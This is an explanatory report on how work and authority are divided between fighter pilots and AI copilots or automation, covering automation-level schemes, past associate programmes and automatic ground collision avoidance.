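# Dividing Tasks Between the Pilot and an AI Copilot in Crewed Fighter Aircraft

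## What a fighter crew does and what it means to share authority with a machine

An AI copilot is software aboard a crewed aircraft that performs or advises on the crew's tasks. It may or may not control the flight path. Engineers first tried the idea for fighters in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. By 2026, test pilots had sat in modified F-16s while software flew combat manoeuvres it had learned by trial and error in simulation.

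Pilots will probably stay aboard for a long time. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) cites the U.S. Air Force's March 2025 announcement of the F-47, a new crewed fighter. Air forces therefore have to decide which of the pilot's tasks the software should take, in which circumstances, and which one prevails when pilot and software disagree. Will Roper, then the U.S. Air Force's acquisition chief, raised that question publicly around a 2020 flight in which an AI controlled a U-2's radar.

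### The work of one sortie

On one combat flight, or sortie, a fighter crew has at least nine kinds of work, and several of them run at once.

| Task | What the crew does | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Holds attitude, speed and height; manoeuvres against an opponent | Under a second to a few seconds |
| Avoiding the ground and other aircraft | Watches terrain, height, wingmen and other traffic | A few seconds at low level |
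| Navigation | Keeps to the route, the fuel plan and the time over target | Minutes |
| Radar and other sensors | Chooses where to search and which contacts to track | Seconds to a minute |
| Electronic defence | Detects hostile radars and missiles, jams them, releases decoys | Seconds |
| Combat identification | Decides whether a detected aircraft or emitter is friendly, hostile or neutral | Seconds close in, a minute or more at long range |
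| Weapons | Picks target and weapon, reaches a firing position, releases | Seconds close in, a minute or more at long range |
| Failures | Notices a fault, diagnoses it, works through the emergency procedure | About a second to many minutes |
| Directing other aircraft | Gives wingmen, crewed or uncrewed, their targets and positions | Tens of seconds to minutes |

These times are rough, and most follow from speed and distance. An aircraft flying at 500 knots, 300 feet above level ground, reaches the ground about four seconds after it starts to descend at five degrees. Two fighters approaching head-on, each flying at 500 knots, take about two minutes to close a gap of 60 kilometres. Combat at that distance is beyond visual range, and crews fight it with sensors and missiles. In a dogfight, which takes place within visual range, the pilot has to judge distance, angle and closing speed continuously.

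In *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a late-1980s paper from a U.S. Air Force medical research laboratory, McDaniel estimated that a pilot who is continuously watching an automated function can take over about one second after it fails. A pilot who is busy with something else needs several seconds, because he must notice the fault, rebuild his picture of the situation and decide what to do. McDaniel cites no experiment for either figure, so both are a specialist's judgment. Even read generously, they leave little margin when the aircraft is four seconds from the ground. McDaniel concluded that a pilot dares not look away from a critical function whose automation is less than perfectly reliable, so automating it does not free his attention.

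A crew also has to handle many tasks in the same mission. *Manned Simulation Studies Of Aircrew Workload In The F-15 Dual Role Fighter* describes simulator trials in which four two-person crews flew 55 missions at night and in bad weather. Each mission combined terrain following at 300 feet, strict timing over the target, two attacks on ground targets, several engagements with enemy interceptors, and threats from surface-to-air missiles. The crews' workload was manageable when every system worked. The trials tested two-person crews in refined cockpits, so they don't show how one person would have coped.

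### Two seats and one

The crew of the F-15E, a two-seat American strike fighter, divides this work between a pilot in front and a weapon systems officer (WSO) behind. Under the U.S. Air Force's *F-15E* (2020) operations manual, the pilot in command has final authority over operating the aircraft regardless of rank, so a WSO who outranks the pilot still defers on how to fly it. In a briefing before every flight, the two agree who handles the radar, who looks out in which direction and what each does in each phase of the flight.

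The WSO may fly the aircraft only in the quieter parts of the sortie, which exclude take-off, landing, air refuelling, close formation, tactical manoeuvring, weapons delivery, and any flight below 1,000 feet except practice instrument approaches. The crew can rearrange most other duties in the briefing, but they cannot change these limits.

The U.S. Air Force requires crews to transfer control by a fixed procedure because both people must know at every moment who is flying. The person giving up control says "you have the aircraft," and the other answers "I have the aircraft" and lightly shakes the stick. If the intercom fails, a crew member shakes the stick to take control or gently pushes the rudder pedals to pass it.

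The crew member who is not flying also has many duties. During an approach, that person calls out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet above an intermediate level-off and again when it is 100 feet above the height at which the crew must decide whether to land. Near the runway, the same person checks power, speed, landing gear and flaps. Before a descent below the minimum safe altitude, the two crew members confirm with each other that the terrain-following system and radar altimeter are on and working.

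A single-seat pilot loses this second pair of eyes and the ability to do two demanding things at once. During low-level flight on terrain following alone, an F-15E pilot who strays outside the system's limits may not operate any head-down sensor until the aircraft is back within them. The WSO can keep working the radar during that time, but a single-seat aircraft has nobody else to do it.

Still, a second person does not guarantee that every task is covered. McDaniel recounts the crash of an L-1011 airliner that descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp while its crew of three attended to a faulty warning light bulb. One of them could have watched the height while another dealt with the bulb, but none did.

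A second seat also adds weight and changes the aircraft's outline, which might make it easier to detect. Osborn's *Which is Better? .. Two-Man Fighter Crew vs AI-enabled Computer Co-Pilot* discusses China's two-seat version of the J-20 stealth fighter and asks whether a second crew member is worth these drawbacks. Aviation Week's *Researchers See Computers Replacing Cockpit Backseaters* describes much the same dispute in the United States, where the Pentagon was interested in two-seat fighters for electronic warfare and network attack, while industry researchers were betting that computers could take over the back seat.

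### Doing, advising and having authority

A weapon systems officer (WSO) who flies the aircraft in cruise is performing a task, and one who calls out an altitude is giving advice. Neither activity gives the WSO authority, the right to make a decision take effect, which stays with the pilot in command. Distinguishing between tasks, advice and authority matters more with software than with people, because people who say an AI "controls" a radar or an aircraft often don't make clear which of the three they mean.

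McDaniel treated automation in a fighter as a delegation of authority by the pilot. Like any delegation, it lasts only while the delegate performs acceptably and the situation allows it, and the pilot must be able to take it back at will. He allowed no exceptions, and he held that nobody may delegate the authority to use lethal weapons to a machine. This is clear enough as a statement of law and command, but less clear in practice, because the right to decide is of little use to a pilot who has no time to exercise it or has a false picture of the situation.

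### Where to divide a task

The oldest method of dividing work between people and machines is to list what each does better. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) trace it to a 1951 study of air traffic control led by Paul Fitts. McDaniel thought the method too simple for a fighter, where designers may have to automate minor functions just to keep the pilot's workload bearable, regardless of whether the pilot or the machine performs them better.

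Another method divides tasks by level. Moscioni reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has proposed leaving overall strategy and the choice of targets and weapons to a person, and the details of manoeuvre to the machine. He cites this division for uncrewed wingmen. In a crewed fighter, manoeuvres also physically strain the pilot, so it is harder to treat their details as a lower-level matter.

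*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides each task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can set the level of automation separately at each stage, from none to full. Electronic defence, for example, may be automated to a different level at each one.

If an enemy fires a missile from 10 kilometres away and it averages 1,000 metres per second, the crew has ten seconds to respond to the warning.

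Acquiring means detecting the launch. A sensor picks up the heat of the rocket motor, or a receiver picks up the radar that guides the missile. No pilot can look in every direction at once, so this stage is well suited to full automation.

In the analysis stage, the software works out whether the signal comes from a missile or something harmless, such as a fire on the ground. If it is a missile, the software also works out whether it is coming towards this aircraft, how it is guided and when it will arrive. The pilot could check some of this by looking outside, which would take a second or more.

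The next step is to choose a response. Flares are hot decoys that draw heat-seeking missiles away, and chaff is a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. Jamming and a hard turn are also possible. The software might list these options, recommend one, or choose one itself.

The last stage is action, which a designer may want to split again. It might be sensible to let the software release flares and leave hard turns to the pilot. Releasing flares by mistake wastes a limited stock and may give away the aircraft's position. A mistaken hard turn at low level can crash the aircraft into the ground or a wingman, and it subjects a pilot who may have been looking down at a display to several times the force of gravity.

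Each stage also depends on the earlier ones. If the software misidentifies a ground fire as a missile, a pilot who approves its recommendation is responding to a missile that does not exist. He keeps formal authority over the choice, but the software's analysis has already largely determined it.

### Consent, exception and override

Under action by consent, the machine proposes an action and takes it only after the pilot approves, whereas under action by exception it acts unless the pilot stops it. McDaniel put these at levels 6 and 7 of a scale that runs from 0 (no automation) to 10 (total automation). At level 6, the system waits indefinitely for the pilot's "go". At level 7, it announces what it is about to do, waits for a fixed time and then does it.

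If the pilot doesn't answer, the machine acts under management by exception but not under management by consent, whether he is silent because he agrees, is busy or has lost consciousness. In the missile example, a pilot absorbed in another task could spend several of the ten seconds giving consent. Management by exception saves that time, but the machine may act on a mistake that the crew was too busy to catch. If the veto period is very short, the pilot learns what the machine is about to do but has little chance to stop it.

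An override is a control that lets the pilot cancel or replace what the machine is doing. McDaniel wanted it to be available continuously and, for critical functions, to require only a single control action. After an override, the function should hold a safe or neutral state until the pilot's first input, so that there is no moment when nobody is flying. He also wanted an automatic function to prompt a pilot who seems incapacitated and take over only if the pilot doesn't respond, although in a dive there may not be time to wait for a response.

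Takeover, in which the pilot takes a task back, can be dangerous. McDaniel mentions an unnamed aircraft whose manual backup was so hard to fly that crews lost aircraft while practising with it. Handover, in which the pilot passes a task to the machine, fails when the pilot loses track of who is doing which task. A B-1A bomber crashed, killing one crew member, after its pilot forgot that the crew had switched fuel transfer from automatic to manual. When the wings moved forward, the aircraft was out of balance, and the automatic stability system hid the worsening handling until recovery was impossible. F-15E crews guard against this kind of confusion with a spoken exchange and a shake of the stick, and software needs some equivalent.

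The division of work can also change in flight. The pilot changes it in adaptable automation, while in adaptive automation the machine does, for instance when it detects that the pilot is overloaded. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo discuss adaptive automation in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, for operators who supervise several uncrewed vehicles and occasionally have to step in. Changing the division in flight also raises the question of who has authority over the change. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes a study that compared a computer that suggests a new division of the task with one that imposes it, across the four stages. In a fighter, an imposed change could move a task when the pilot has the least attention to spare for noticing it.

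### Trust and reliance

Pilots may not use a system even if it works. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as using the system, checking it or ignoring it. A pilot may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload leaves no alternative. Experiments on the subject therefore cannot use a questionnaire about trust in place of a record of what pilots did.

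Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at a given task in given conditions. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. Overtrust can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as it did in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

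Pilots also need to calibrate their trust separately for each function. A pilot may be right to trust a system's radar tracking but wrong to trust its identification of the same contact. The Air Force already makes this kind of distinction by barring F-15E crews from using the fuel figures that arrive over the fighter data link as their primary fuel check. Baber and Waterson's group divides trust further into capability, predictability and integrity (whether an agent stays within the team's goals and its legal and ethical limits), and proposes moving functions between team members as these scores change. The group explored the idea with four simulated agents in a maze, so it is still a proposal, with no evidence yet about pilots.

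### The circumstances that change the answer

The same pilot and the same software may need a different division of work five minutes later. Six circumstances account for most of the difference between cases:

- Time available. If the pilot's reaction time is longer than the time left, a rule that requires consent amounts to a decision not to act.
- Workload. A busy pilot gains most from help and is least able to check it. Asking for approval adds work of its own.
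- Quality of data. Software that performs well on clean sensor data may fail on missing or wrong inputs, and McDaniel's rules require it to mark uncertain information as uncertain.
- An opponent who deceives. Weather does not study the system. An enemy can, and may send signals that set off a false missile warning or make one aircraft look like another. Reliability in tests without such an enemy says little about this.
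- The state of the pilot's body. Acceleration can make a pilot black out, and a disoriented pilot may be certain of an attitude that the aircraft does not have. An override assumes someone fit to use it.
- Whether an error can be undone. The crew can point a radar back where it was a moment ago. They can replace wasted flares after landing. Nobody can recall a bullet, and a collision with the ground is final.

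## The Pilot's Associate and its successors: agreeing the division before take-off

In the 1980s, DARPA and the U.S. Air Force set out to build an electronic crew member for a single-seat fighter. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes a network of cooperating expert systems that would help the pilot manage information and control the aircraft. DARPA also wanted to use the fighter cockpit as a demanding test for speech processing, knowledge-based software and parallel computers from research it was funding under its Strategic Computing Program.

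### Five programs and a guess about the pilot

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) groups the five parts of the finished design into two assessors, two planners and a pilot interface. Of the assessors, situation assessment tracked events outside the aircraft and system status tracked the aircraft's health. One planner handled the mission and the other tactics. The interface managed what the pilot saw and heard.

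Suppose a fuel pump fails while an enemy fighter is closing. The system status module calculates how much fuel the engines can still reach. The mission planner looks for a shorter route home, and the tactics planner rules out any manoeuvre that burns too much fuel. The pilot needs one recommendation, so the modules have to share their results.

Boeing built an early version of the Pilot's Associate. *Pilots's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes prototypes of four expert systems, which Boeing ran both on a specialised computer and with an engineering flight simulator.

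The interface also has to track what the pilot is trying to do. A human back-seater who sees the pilot turn hard and arm a missile can tell that the plan has changed. Software that had to be told would add to the pilot's work when the pilot is already busy. It can instead infer intent from the pilot's actions, and the best account of how to do this comes from the U.S. Army's successor project.

### The Army's version, in a helicopter

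The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate extended the Air Force's work to a two-seat attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller 1999), co-written by Matthew Hannen of Boeing, describes an $80 million contract and a system built around a model of the crew's tasks. Before take-off, the designers represent the mission in this model as a network of tasks, each with conditions that start and end it. In flight, the software compares what the crew does with the stored pattern for each task.

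Miller's example is small-arms fire, which the helicopter's sensors can't detect. The crew swerves, swings a weapon round and starts talking on the radio. The software matches this combination to the pattern for "actions on contact", the drill for meeting an unexpected enemy, infers that the crew is under fire and rearranges the displays. Four small lighted buttons show its current estimates of the mission phase, each pilot's most important task and the software's own most important task. A pilot can press a button to correct a wrong estimate.

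The design allocated tasks in a similar way. For each task, the crew approved in advance the ways it could be divided between people and software. For example, the task of reporting an enemy sighting could go to the copilot alone, to the software with the copilot's approval, or to the software alone. The crew could mark one division as strongly preferred. In flight, the software would choose only among the approved divisions, weighing the crew's preferences against workload and other drawbacks.

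Boeing tested the system in its full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona, in early 1998. Four two-pilot crews each flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour to an hour and a half. They flew half of the scenarios and half of the missions with the associate, and the rest without it. They had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in both conditions, so any difference came from the associate.

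On a standard workload questionnaire, the pilots' average score fell from 57 to 46 with the associate. The largest drop was in time pressure, from about 62 to 46. The pilots also rated their own effectiveness over half a point higher on a five-point scale, although the workload questionnaire's performance item showed no significant difference. The software sometimes switched to "actions on contact" when the crew meant to continue past the threat. Even so, the pilots said the system was almost always predictable, and all eight left every display function on throughout their full missions, although they could have turned any of them off.

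The project aimed for more than these results support. The software inferred intent only for actions on contact, and it did not allocate tasks because the team ran short of time and money. The pilots therefore judged software that rearranged their screens, where mistakes are easy to correct. The trial did not test whether they would accept software that took a task from them or gave one back. The evidence is also subjective and comes from eight people who knew which system they were using. Miller reports no objective performance measures because the team was still analysing those data.

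Reporters and officials flew with the associate in a prototype AH-64D Apache at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground, according to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate makes public debut*. Such a demonstration shows that the software runs in a real aircraft, but it can't show whether a crew fights better with it.

### PACT: six levels and a contract

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project returned to the fast-jet problem and looked more closely at authority. It began with a "safety net" that would fly the aircraft while the pilot was unconscious or disoriented. Taylor, Brown and Dickson recalled in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, given at a NATO symposium in April 2002, that aircrew had cautiously accepted the idea, but that overriding the pilot's authority had proved "hard to sell". The project therefore looked for a way to let the machine act without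 taking authority from the pilot.

It combined three modules. The first monitored the aircraft, the threats and the terrain, and recommended actions. The second estimated the pilot's state from brain activity, heart rate, gaze, control movements and the circumstances of the flight. The third tracked the mission plan and managed the division of tasks between the pilot and the computer. The team devised a scheme called pilot authorisation and control of tasks (PACT) to describe that division.

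| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | The whole task |
| 1 | At call | Advises if the pilot asks | Asks, decides and acts |
| 2 | Advisory | Offers advice without waiting for a request | Accepts or rejects the advice, and acts |
| 3 | In support | Advises, then acts if the pilot authorises it | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Announces an action and takes it unless the pilot revokes it | Revokes the action if it is wrong |
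| 5 | Automatic | The whole task | Monitors, and can interrupt |

In PACT, level 3 is action by consent and level 4 is action by exception. The designers took some of the level names from land forces' terms for kinds of support, so that military users would recognise the relationships. PACT breaks the job into small tasks and gives each a single level, whereas Parasuraman's model sets a level for each of four stages. PACT's approach is cruder but easier to remember in a cockpit.

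The pilot can keep personal default levels, choose levels during mission planning, or change them in flight by voice, touch screen or switches on the throttle and stick. He can also agree to rules under which the software changes a level in certain conditions. Taylor and his colleagues call the resulting agreements a contract, a word aircrew already used in cooperative air defence.

The rules for chaff show how detailed a contract can be. In the project's demonstration, the default for releasing chaff was level 5. If less than 30 per cent of the stock remained, the level could drop to 4, 2 or 0, but the contract ruled out levels 3 and 1. A drop makes sense because a mistaken release does little harm when there is plenty of chaff aboard, but near the end of the supply it might leave the pilot with none for a real missile.

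### One missile attack, level by level

The levels are easiest to understand in the context of a particular flight. In a hypothetical transit over friendly territory, a pilot might set jamming and flares to level 2, because a warning there is more likely to be false than real, and at level 2 a false warning takes only a glance at the display. For hostile territory, Taylor and colleagues give a worked storyboard in which a single jet is leaving an enemy airfield it has just attacked, flying at 450 knots and between 100 and 300 feet. Its warning receiver picks up the radar of an SA-8, a short-range surface-to-air missile system.

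Four levels come into play within about six seconds:

- Jamming is at level 3. The software offers it, and the pilot accepts. If he had said nothing, the jammer would have stayed off.
- The evasive turn is at level 2. The software recommends a direction and the pilot flies it.
- Chaff is at level 5, so the first release needs no approval.
- The stock then falls below 30 per cent, and chaff drops to level 4. The software announces the next release and goes ahead unless the pilot cancels it. Silence now has the opposite effect from silence about the jammer.

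The chaff dispenser then fails, and the pilot looks down to reset its power as a missile approaches. The software releases flares at level 5. It detects that he is still looking down and repeats a spoken warning with the missile's direction until he acknowledges it. It also begins an automatic evasive manoeuvre at level 5. The pilot interrupts this with his own manoeuvre five seconds before impact. The missile explodes 200 metres away. A second missile explodes closer and damages the fuel system.

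The software now estimates that the pilot is under stress because he has not responded to advice to drop his external tanks, his eyes stay on the route display, and the aircraft is losing height. Under the rules he agreed before the flight, jamming and flares go from level 3 to level 4. The automatic evasive manoeuvre drops from level 3 to level 2 because fuel is short. When the pilot asks why the levels have changed, the display gives reduced pilot capacity as the reason.

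The storyboard illustrates well what contracts can do, but also how hard they might be to follow. One estimate of the pilot's state raises two levels, while the fuel shortage lowers a third at the same moment. The planned level for flares and evasion on this leg is 3, but both run at 5 during the first attack, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the scheme's designers can leave this unclear on paper, a pilot with a missile inbound could also lose track of it.

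Taylor and his colleagues extend the same rules to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's attitude or motion. They cite a study that attributed about a fifth of the U.S. Air Force's most serious mishaps between 1991 and 2000 to disorientation. For a pilot who knows that he is disoriented but can't overcome it, the proposed contract puts recovery of the aircraft at level 4. At that level the software can act without an answer from the pilot, who may be unable to give one, because he consented on the ground. Consent in advance is the scheme's most useful idea, because a pilot can take his time considering a rule in the briefing room but may have only two seconds to consider a warning in flight.

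The evidence for it is thin. RAF test pilot Phil O'Dell repeatedly flew the missile attack and the rerouting successfully. The team had designed that mission so that a pilot without such help would fail, but the paper describes no comparison flights without it. The disorientation sequences were added later, on paper.

### The Munich associates: helping as little as possible

Axel Schulte's group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich gives its associate more initiative but restricts how the associate uses it. The associate supports a two-person helicopter crew that also directs several uncrewed aircraft. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) sets the basic rule that the associate should leave the crew alone for as long as possible. It draws the crew's attention to the most important task if they are neglecting it, and simplifies the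 situation if they have too much to do. It takes over a task only as a last resort, when the crew can't do it and the consequences of failure would be too serious.

To follow these rules, the software must determine whether a pilot is overloaded and why. It infers what the crew is doing from button presses, gaze and speech. For each task, its model stores eight numbers for the demand on different mental resources, including spatial vision, hearing words, manual response and speech. The software combines the numbers for all the tasks under way and adds a penalty where tasks compete. Reading a map while searching a sensor image is harder than reading a map while listening to the radio, because both tasks in the first pair need vision. The software then runs the same calculation over the mission plan to predict overloads.

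When the associate finds a problem, it checks whether the crew is already working on it. If not, it estimates whether the crew could handle the problem alongside its other tasks. If so, the associate displays a message. Otherwise, it might offer a single button that carries out the proposed solution, or a higher level of automation for some other task. For example, if the crew has forgotten the landing check and has no capacity left for it, and the risk is high, the associate does the check, announces it aloud as a colleague would, and adds it to a displayed list of tasks it has taken over.

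Brand and Schulte tested the associate with military helicopter pilots in a simulator and analysed situations in which it prevented or corrected an error. These cases show that the mechanism can help, but a crew deciding whether to rely on it would also want to know how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

The group's recent work concentrates on the inferences the associate depends on. University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Publikationen* lists two 2025 conference papers with experimental evaluations, one of a system that recognises what the pilot is doing and the other of a system that infers a helicopter pilot's intent from plans and goals. Other 2025 papers cover dialogue with the pilot through a large language model and a concept for flying tactical helicopters with one person aboard. The list gives no results, but it shows that researchers still treat inferring a pilot's intentions as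 an open problem nearly four decades after the Pilot's Associate began.

### Who should change the division?

All these projects agreed that the division of work should change during a flight, but they differed on whether only the pilot should change it (adaptable automation) or the machine could too (adaptive automation).

The first argument for adaptive automation is that pilots may be unable to delegate when they most need help. Delegating takes attention, which an overloaded pilot can't spare, and an unconscious pilot can't delegate at all. Brand and Schulte add that automation that only carries out orders will also carry out wrong ones, because only the person giving the orders is pursuing the purpose of the mission. A machine with its own model of the mission might detect that the crew has forgotten something.

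But a pilot can't plan around a division of work that changes without him. He may wait for the software to jam a radar while the software is waiting for him. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign, since an investigator would have to establish who held the task when it went wrong. Taylor and his colleagues favour adaptive changes, but they list the unpredictability of automation, confusion about its current mode, slow recovery of control and loss of skill among the reasons to keep the pilot involved whenever he is capable of acting.

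The dispute depends largely on how well software can detect overload, which is difficult because overload is rare. Suppose the software checks the pilot once a minute during a 90-minute sortie and wrongly reports overload in one check out of a hundred. It will then make about one unnecessary change to the division of tasks per sortie. If the pilot is really overloaded on one sortie in ten, and the software catches every case, about nine changes out of ten will still be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general problem. A detector can be right 99 per cent of the time and still interfere mostly with pilots who are coping well.

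Measurements of the pilot's body help least with the most dangerous kind of disorientation, in which the pilot doesn't know that anything is wrong. Taylor and his colleagues expect the pilot's brain activity and heart rate to look normal in this state. The useful evidence is then the aircraft's drifting attitude or loss of height. That favours triggers based on the aircraft's situation over triggers based on the pilot's mental state, at least where both are available.

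*Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot*, a chapter on airliner crews, proposes that the pilots, the automation and a "third pilot" share authority as partners, instead of the system controlling changes in the division of tasks. This may suit an airliner in cruise, but it doesn't settle who prevails when the partners disagree with ten seconds left, which is the case that matters in a fighter.

A contract agreed before take-off is a better compromise. The software may change the division of tasks, but only in ways the pilot has approved. This works if the pilot can still predict the result, so the contract can't be too elaborate. Five defensive tasks at six levels each allow 7,776 combinations, but a pilot could probably remember two or three settings for the whole group, such as one for transit and one for an attack, with a clear signal when the setting changes. The software could have more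 freedom with displays, where mistakes are easy to undo and the Army's pilots tolerated several of them. It should need much stronger evidence that the pilot can't act in time before it takes over the flight controls.

### Why no air force bought the whole crew member

None of these projects produced a standard fighter copilot, probably for several reasons. One was the amount of expert knowledge that designers had to put into the software. The Army's designers had to model every task that a crew could perform in the helicopter and the alternative ways of doing each one. The Cognitive Cockpit team implemented decision support for defensive measures and rerouting, but still needed more interviews with experts before its software could recommend the right tactics for an incapacitated pilot. A fighter's tasks also change whenever its weapons or its opponents do, so designers would have to keep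 updating this knowledge.

The most contentious functions also had the least evidence behind them. The Army's simulator trial left out task allocation, and the British project's own team wrote in 2002 that monitoring of the pilot was not yet reliable enough to trigger a trustworthy intervention. Certification was a further obstacle. Vertical's *Easing the load*, an undated trade article that looks ahead to helicopter cockpits of 2025 to 2030, found that many companies were studying AI but that it was not yet part of any decision aid that could pass certification.

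Meanwhile, air forces could buy parts of an associate separately. Taylor and his colleagues noted that by 2002 operational systems already included automatic protection against high acceleration, fusion of sensor data and ground-proximity warning. Each of these does one job under conditions that engineers can specify and test, whereas an associate that coordinates everything has to assess the whole situation correctly, including the pilot's intentions.

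Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reported at the end of the contract that the Army and Boeing were passing the Army's results to Boeing's uncrewed combat aircraft programme. The Munich group uses a related idea, in which crews give uncrewed aircraft whole tasks and leave the details to onboard software.

Researchers have also continued to study pilot monitoring. In *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management*, Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues examine it for the U.S. Army's next generation of helicopters. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a testbed for dividing autonomy between a pilot and an AI, and treats that division as a condition for useful cooperation. Current cockpit assistants that advise without acting are at about PACT level 2, where wrong advice takes effect only if the pilot acts on it.

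## Automatic ground collision avoidance: the system that takes the controls without asking

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one of the parts that air forces bought separately, has more control over the aircraft than the electronic crew members ever had. When a fighter is about to hit the ground, the system takes the controls without asking the pilot, flies the aircraft clear and then hands control back. U.S. Air Force F-16s have carried it since late 2014, and F-35s since 2019.

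The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot who has not noticed the danger, or cannot avoid it, flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to this type of accident.

Engineers tried warnings first. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give three reasons these were not enough. False alarms wear down trust in the warnings. An unconscious or disoriented pilot can't use them. A pilot who is fit to respond may still misread the warning or fly the escape maneuver badly.

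### The last second and a half

The software uses precise navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a digital terrain map, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16 and the F-35. Throughout the flight, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment and compares that path with the terrain map. It does not move the controls as long as the path stays clear. The Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety, who has flown with the system since 2014, said in The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) that it "works completely in the background".

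As an aircraft dives, the pilot has less time left to start a recovery that would avoid the ground. The system takes the controls when 1.5 seconds of that time remain, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

The height at which the software must take over depends on the dive. At 500 knots and 45 degrees nose-down over flat ground, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) uses about 1,550 feet. A second and a half before the pull-up must begin, the aircraft is at roughly 2,450 feet. In a five-degree descent at the same speed, the pull-up needs only about 20 feet, and the same second and a half begins at about 130 feet. Both examples leave out the time needed to roll upright and build up to 5 g, which would raise the figures. A single trigger height would not work, because 2,450 feet would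 rule out low-level flight and 130 feet would be too late to save an aircraft in a steep dive.

An aircraft that starts the five-degree descent from 300 feet reaches the trigger a little over two seconds later. By McDaniel's estimates, that is enough time for a pilot who is watching the height to act before the software does, but not for one who is busy with something else.

To recover, the software first rolls the aircraft upright, with its wings level, because pulling back while upside down would steer it into the ground. It then pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

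The system is rated level 5 on the British PACT scale. The pilot can override it, add to its recovery, or turn it off. Lockheed Martin describes a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. The software began to roll his F-16 upright, and he regained consciousness in time to pull harder than the software did.

The F-22 has a simpler version, in which the pilot sets a minimum altitude and the software treats it as the ground. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* contrasts this fixed "line in the sky" with the systems in the F-16 and F-35, where the recovery height changes with the terrain below.

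### Why avoiding the collision comes last

The designers ranked three rules in order of priority: the system must do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, it must not impede the mission, and it must avoid the collision. When the rules conflict, the software should follow the higher-ranked one, even though avoiding the collision is the system's whole purpose.

Putting "do no harm" ahead of avoiding a collision means that the software should leave the controls alone when there is reason to doubt the aircraft's measured position, even though the pilot then has no protection. If the navigation system has drifted by half a mile, for example, the map may show a ridge ahead where there is only a valley. Software that put avoiding the collision first should pull up to be safe, but a sudden 5 g pull can hurt a pilot who is looking over his shoulder, or send the aircraft into a wingman above. FAA VAIL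 Project material on similar systems for civil aircraft also puts "do no harm" first and explains it as a duty not to make safety worse.

The second rule is to avoid nuisance activations, which are automatic interventions that disturb the pilot's task when no intervention is needed. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, words the rule strictly, saying the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. An unneeded pull-up during a low attack would spoil the pilot's aim and might lift the aircraft into view of enemy radar.

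Real emergencies are also very rare. If 600 F-16s had flown with the system from late 2014 to April 2022, the 12 F-16 saves recorded by then would average one per 375 aircraft-years. This is only a rough guide, because the number of equipped aircraft changed over that time. But even one unwanted pull-up per aircraft per year would outnumber the saves by hundreds to one. Most pilots would know the system only as a nuisance, and many would turn it off. The second rule therefore also serves the third, because the system can't prevent a crash when it is off.

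### Letting pilots set the trigger

To find out when pilots would consider an automatic pull-up too early, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The developers measured nuisance as time rather than as height above the ground, which earlier work had used.

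Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the period in which the software has to act. It starts when pilots no longer consider a recovery premature and ends when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. They also found that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is both late and hard. A hard pull-up can wait until the pilot has no workable plan of his own, whereas a gentle one has to start before then.

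The pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system does not activate sooner than they would act themselves. This late activation also solves much of the problem with the electronic crew members, which had to infer from gaze, speech or heart rate whether a pilot could cope. If the aircraft has passed the point at which a capable pilot would have acted, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Auto GCAS does not have to determine which, because the same manoeuvre suits all three cases.

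### Counting the saves

The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (April 2022) reported an official total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved, and its *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (November 2025) repeated those figures. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s. If these are the same 12 aircraft, the three single-seat F-22s bring the total to 16 pilots.

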